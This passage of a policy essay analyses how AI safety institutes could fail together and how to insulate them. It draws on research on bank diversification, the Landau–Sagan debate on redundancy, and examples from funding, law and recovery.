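In these calculations, a new institution may fail to help but never does harm. Research on banks shows that diversification can also do harm. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification lowers each bank's chance of failing but makes a crisis that strikes many banks more likely.

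Suppose two banks each hold their own book of loans. Each book can lose anything from nothing to £10 million, with every amount equally likely, and a bank fails if it loses more than £8 million. Each bank then fails 20% of the time, and if the two books' losses are unrelated, both fail 4% of the time. If each bank swaps half of its loans for half of the other's, both lose the same amount, the average of the two books' losses, which exceeds £8 million 8% of the time. The swap cuts each bank's chance of failing from 20% to 8% but doubles the chance that both fail, from 4% to 8%.

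Wagner concludes that if a joint crisis does damage beyond that of the individual failures, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount may be very small. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied the same tension from a regulator's side in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. They found that the danger comes from banks diversifying in similar ways, and suggested that regulators reward banks for diversifying differently from one another.

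This applies to AI safety nonprofits that share donors. Suppose there are five nonprofits and five donors, and each donor independently has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given period. A nonprofit fails if it loses more than half of its income.

| Funding arrangement | Each nonprofit fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| One donor each, all different | 20% | 0.03% |
| Three donors each, in five different combinations | 10.4% | 0.7% |
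| The same five donors for everyone, in equal parts | 5.8% | 5.8% |

A director who cares only about her own nonprofit would choose the last arrangement, but it makes total loss across the field about 180 times as likely as it is under the first. The middle arrangement, in which neighbouring nonprofits share some donors but not all, halves each nonprofit's risk and keeps the chance of total loss below 1%. No nonprofit can arrange this alone, so it would take some coordination among donors.

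Other results concern losses so large that one can outweigh all the rest. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) found in *Diversification disasters* that whether risk-sharing between banks harms society depends critically on how the risks are distributed. When it is harmful, the best outcome for society has less sharing and fewer massive collapses.

The reason is how fast the chance of a loss shrinks as the loss grows. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds some large amount x is proportional to x^(-α). An investor who holds equal parts of n independent risks suffers an average loss above x mainly when a single risk loses more than nx. Any of the n risks could do this, so the chance is proportional to n × (nx)^(-α), which equals n^(1-α) × x^(-α). With α = 2, spreading money over four risks cuts the chance of a given large loss to a quarter. With α = 0.5, it doubles the chance. Spreading reduces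 the chance only when α is above 1, and at or below that value the expected loss is infinite.

*Value at risk and efficiency under dependence and heavy-tailedness* reports a similar division for risks that also share common shocks. If investors can hold every risk in the model, diversification is best when tails are moderately heavy and inferior when they are extremely heavy. Real losses are always limited, but Ibragimov and Walden found in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that diversification can still be inferior if the range of possible losses is wide enough.

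These heavy-tail results probably don't apply to safety institutions. An institution's losses fall in a narrow range, because it can lose no more than all of its capacity. The harm from a danger that every tester missed could be enormous, but a second institute gives the world another chance to spot the danger. It doesn't absorb half of the harm, as a second investor would absorb half of the loss on a loan.

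Shared methods are a more serious concern. The legal scholar Romano (2019) warned against harmonising financial regulation worldwide, because rules that push banks into a bad strategy would then do damage beyond any one regulator's territory. The international network's joint guidance on testing carries a similar risk. If the guidance recommended a test that missed a dangerous ability, ten members could all report that the same model was safe.

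One remedy is for institutions to differ on purpose. *Anti-Herding Regulation* (2015) argues that governments should sometimes treat similar people differently to stop them from all behaving the same way. The network could likewise ask two members to test a model by the agreed method and a third to design its own test without seeing theirs. This would make the results harder to compare, but it would check whether the agreed method works.

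### Landau, Sagan and the duplication of public agencies

Scholars of public administration debated whether duplicated agencies are wasteful long before AI safety institutes existed. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication. He described an airliner whose pilot landed safely despite a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft, and argued that public agencies need similar reserves.

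Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's main claim, that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" are enough for "geometric increases in reliability". In other words, each extra unit divides the chance of total failure by the same number. The size of that number depends on how independent the units are. It is 5 for independent institutions that each fail 20% of the time, but a common shock can bring it close to 1, so adding another institution barely helps.

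His other argument depends less on institutions being independent of politics. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he writes that an organisation with the smallest possible number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying over $400 million for an average rocket launch until a second company showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million. Two safety institutes that test some of the same models can catch each other's mistakes in the same way, even if a single political shock could close both.

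Additional institutions often won't provide backup if one fails. Blanken and Lepore, in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish true redundancy from arrangements that look like it, including expanded capacity. If two institutes each test a different half of the new models, the second expands capacity but does not back up the first. If the first closes, nobody tests its half.

Scott Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argued against duplication. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that more guards could mean less security. He reasoned that an extra guard might be working for the attackers, each guard might relax and count on the others to act, and people who felt safer might take more risks.

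Sagan illustrated the second of these, which he called social shirking, with invented numbers. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness under Sagan's rule and under two of Bunn's alternatives, in which each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion.

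| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points | Bunn: minus 15% | Bunn: minus 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, the best number of guards is two, and six are useless. Under the mildest rule, more guards always help within this range. Bunn thought a complete collapse was implausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He also described ways that adding guards can help: guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and a larger force can make people work in pairs so that no insider is ever alone. He read Sagan's article as a warning to think carefully, not as proof that sites should stop hiring.

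Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation. In the simulation, the insider threat alone made security decline as managers hired more guards, partly because the managers' ability to supervise did not grow with the force. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system close to the point where an insider could do great damage. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it is not based on data about real guards.

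Shirking could easily occur among AI safety institutes, because a finance minister looking for savings can cite a neighbouring country's institute as a reason to cut funding. In the severe case, a little shirking would cancel the benefit of adding a sixth institute. If its arrival led governments to neglect all six, the benefit would disappear once each one's chance of failing in the shock rose from 80% to 83%. In the mild case, that chance would have to rise from 40% to about 47%.

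Institutes also pose a risk similar to that of the insider. Each one that holds unreleased models or test material on biological weapons is another place from which they could leak, and after a bad leak developers might stop sharing models with every institute. A sixth institution lowers the chance of total loss in the severe case by about 0.7 percentage points. If it had even a 0.7% chance per period of causing a leak that ended all sharing, it would bring no net benefit to pre-release testing. This is a reason to give the most sensitive access to few institutions and let the others work with public models.

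Landau and Sagan wrote as if the people in charge wanted the agencies to succeed. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a politician who chooses how many agencies should handle a task when the agencies have their own aims. Duplication helps the politician when none of the agencies shares her aims. It helps less if even one roughly does, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each leaves the effort to the others. By analogy, a country with one well-run institute that its government trusts would gain little from a second at home. Its reason to support institutes abroad is that a later government may want something different.

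### Forms of insulation

No form of insulation works against every mechanism of joint failure. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Form | Common cause | Transmission | Shared dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that establishes the institution | Slows closure | Slows closure | No help |
| Budget for several years | Outlasts short shocks | Gives time to resist pressure | No help |
| Several funders | Helps if their fortunes differ | Helps if they don't copy one another | Strong for money |
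| Guaranteed access to models | No help | No help | Strong for models |
| Published tools and data | Preserves knowledge | Preserves knowledge | Preserves knowledge, but spreads errors |
| Agreement to take over work | Weak, since helpers suffer too | Useful | Weak if helpers use the same supplier |

An institution backed by law is harder to close, because the government has to win a vote to repeal the law. UK AISI has no such law. The US Food and Drug Administration does, and it can order companies to recall medical devices, yet Rost reports that its workforce was cut by about 15%. A law can protect an agency's duties without protecting the staff who carry them out. It can also be too weak to bind a government. British law has set a target of 0.7% of national income for foreign aid since 2015, but ministers cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, and the law required only that they explain why to Parliament.

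Multi-year budgets, like those Britain and Canada gave their institutes, reduce the number of funding votes an institute faces while its government is hostile to safety work. Suppose governments turn hostile for two years. An institute that needs money every year is certain to face a hostile vote. One whose budget is renewed every five years, on a date unrelated to the shock, has a 40% chance of facing one. If every hostile vote closed an institute, longer budgets would lower the chance of failing in the shock from 100%, as in the complete case, to 40%, as in the mild case. The group as a whole gets this benefit only if renewal dates differ between countries.

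Legislatures can break such promises. The US Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to keep it out of yearly politics. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already granted for the next two years, and within weeks the corporation announced it would close.

An institution with several funders can survive the loss of one. The United States paid 22% of the regular budget of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, until it stopped in 2011. UNESCO had to cut its programmes but kept working. However, if the same funders support every institution, as in the table of donors above, losing them can close all the institutions at once. An endowment would remove the dependence on donors' yearly decisions, but at a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, replacing UK AISI's £66 million would take £1.65 billion.

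The EU has gone furthest towards guaranteed access to models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This right depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe, and it cannot override an American export order. A treaty could bind the American government too, but governments can leave treaties. Rost points out that any member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Even so, 90 days is far more warning than Anthropic's foreign users got in June 2026.

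Publishing an institute's tools is the cheapest way to protect its work against closure. UK AISI's software for running evaluations, Inspect, is open source, so other institutes could keep using it if UK AISI closed tomorrow. Rost calls this only a partial protection, because tools are of limited use without an institution with the authority to act on the results. Wide use of one tool also creates a shared dependency, since a flaw in the software could distort tests in every country that relies on it.

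Agreements to take over another institution's work are common in disaster relief. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, American states send one another staff and equipment, but each may keep what it needs for its own protection. This works well for a local disaster such as a hurricane in Florida, but in the spring of 2020 every state had declared an emergency over COVID-19, and few had anything to spare. Wagner's result about banks also applies when banks insure one another, for a related reason. Institutions that carry one another's losses are individually safer but more exposed to a joint collapse. An institute that promised to take on the work of two others could fail under the load.

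The network has no agreement of this kind, but a proposal in Mengesha (2026), *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, could grow into one. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in a given emergency and what resources they would commit. The registry would look for gaps and overlaps, and an organisation that broke its commitments could forfeit a bond. Mengesha has harmful AI incidents in mind, but the same format would work for "the American institute closes" or "every foreign institute loses access to new models". The institutes could also rehearse, as Bunn recommended doing with mock attacks to learn how guard forces really perform. If one institute pretended to be closed for a week, the others would quickly learn which of its tests none of them could run.

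Mengesha also gives a reason why governments neglect such precautions. Preparing for failure benefits everyone a little, but only those who prepare pay for it. A government that secures its own institute pays the full cost, while every country gains from the lower chance of total loss. Opening a new institute at least brings the government some publicity.

### Rebuilding after a shock

How long an institution stays closed can matter as much as how often it closes. Suppose an institute operates for 20 years on average before failing. If rebuilding takes five years, it is closed for 5 years in every 25, or 20% of the time. If rebuilding takes one year, it is closed about 5% of the time. Two independent institutes would both be closed 4% of the time with slow rebuilding and about 0.2% of the time with fast rebuilding. Faster rebuilding therefore greatly reduces the time both are closed, even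 if no institutions are added and no failures are prevented.

Recovery is far easier if at least one institution survives the shock and can help the others rebuild. In the severe case, at least one of the five survives a shock 67% of the time. Adding a sixth institution raises this to 74%, and insulating one of the five raises it to 84%. In the complete case, only an insulated institution can survive a shock.

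A surviving institution can pass on only the knowledge it has. When ICARDA took its seeds back from Svalbard, it still had people who could grow them. Specialists in testing AI models are harder to keep, because AI companies want to hire them. If a closed institute had 100 specialists, and half of those still available took permanent jobs elsewhere each year, it could call back 50 after one year but only about six after a four-year term of government.

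German science offers some evidence that people are harder to replace than equipment. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. The bombed departments soon recovered, but those that had lost scientists produced less for decades. AI testing changes much faster than physics or chemistry did, so some of the old knowledge would be out of date anyway. Losing records is therefore less serious for AI testing, but a long gap in practice is more serious.

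The best preparation is probably to spread know-how across several places before a shock, for example by lending staff to other institutes for a year at a time. A surviving institute could also offer temporary posts to people who lost their jobs abroad. Security rules may prevent this where it would help most, because an institute that tests for threats to national security may not be able to give foreigners access to its most sensitive work. Relationships with developers also take time to rebuild, so even a new team with perfect records might wait months for access to its first unreleased model.

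### Accountability and influence

Insulation has drawbacks that these calculations leave out. Voters have a legitimate interest in being able to change what a public body does, and a badly run institute that nobody can close is worse than none. Insulation also removes the threat of closure. In Ting's model, a politician who can end an agency's role may not need a second agency, because that threat disciplines the first.

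The objection is weaker than it looks for UK AISI, because the lack of a law has not made the institute especially democratic. Ministers created it and, by Rost's count, changed its mandate twice in 15 months without legislation. The Food and Drug Administration, which has had a legal mandate for decades, gets Rost's highest rating for accountability. It publishes summaries of its decisions, holds advisory meetings in public and answers to Congress. These are one analyst's ratings, and judging a medical device is simpler than judging an advanced AI model, but they show that an agency can be hard to abolish and still answerable to the public.

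A better objection is that an independent institute could lose influence. Irving says much of UK AISI's value lies in its private advice to ministers, who may be less willing to confide in a body they cannot direct. But closeness to government also has risks. The American centre was working closely with the White House when officials told it to pause its reports on models.

Central banks offer a compromise. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the Bank decides which interest rates will meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in an open letter. Similarly, a government could decide which dangers its institute should look for, while a law protected the institute's budget, access to models and right to publish its findings. Ministers could still narrow the list of dangers until the institute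 had little of importance to test, but they would have to do so in public.
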